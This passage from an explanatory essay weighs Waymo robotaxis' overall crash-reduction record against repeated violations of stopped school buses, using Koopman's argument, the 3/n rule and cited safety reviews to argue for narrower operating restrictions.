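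Critics answer that an average can hide a repeated, foreseeable failure. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 serious-injury crashes over some distance and the robotaxis caused 12. If one more robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child, the reduction would fall from 88% to 87%. Violations that injured no one wouldn't change the figure.

Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even when nobody is hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". By late January 2026, the Austin and Atlanta districts had counted about 32 violations, and Waymo said none had involved a collision. By the 3/n rule, that record shows only that the chance of a collision per violation is below about 9%. If the true chance were 1%, 32 violations would still pass without a collision 72% of the time, but a much larger fleet with the same fault would eventually hit someone.

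*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that being safer than a human driver overall doesn't settle who bears the remaining risk or whether the company was negligent. A fleet could reduce total injuries by protecting people in cars but expose children at bus stops to a new danger, and the children's parents could fairly object.

Current rules don't fully settle the dispute. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that an earlier UN regulation and the EU rule both use human driving as their baseline, but that it is still unclear how to handle issues beyond net accident statistics.

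Part of the disagreement comes from using the overall crash record to answer different questions. If that record holds up, it is a strong reason to let robotaxis operate, but a poor reason to tolerate a known fault that the company could correct or avoid. Waiting until a school bus folds its stop arm delays a passenger by perhaps a minute and doesn't reduce the benefit of fewer crashes elsewhere. School buses are also too common to excuse as rare surprises, as Tech Brew notes.

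The choice is harder when a repair isn't ready. A developer could compare the injuries a restriction might prevent with those it might cause, and look for a narrower restriction than an eight-hour shutdown. Waymo could, for example, have kept its cars off streets with school-bus stops during pick-up times until its cars had encountered enough stopped buses without a violation.
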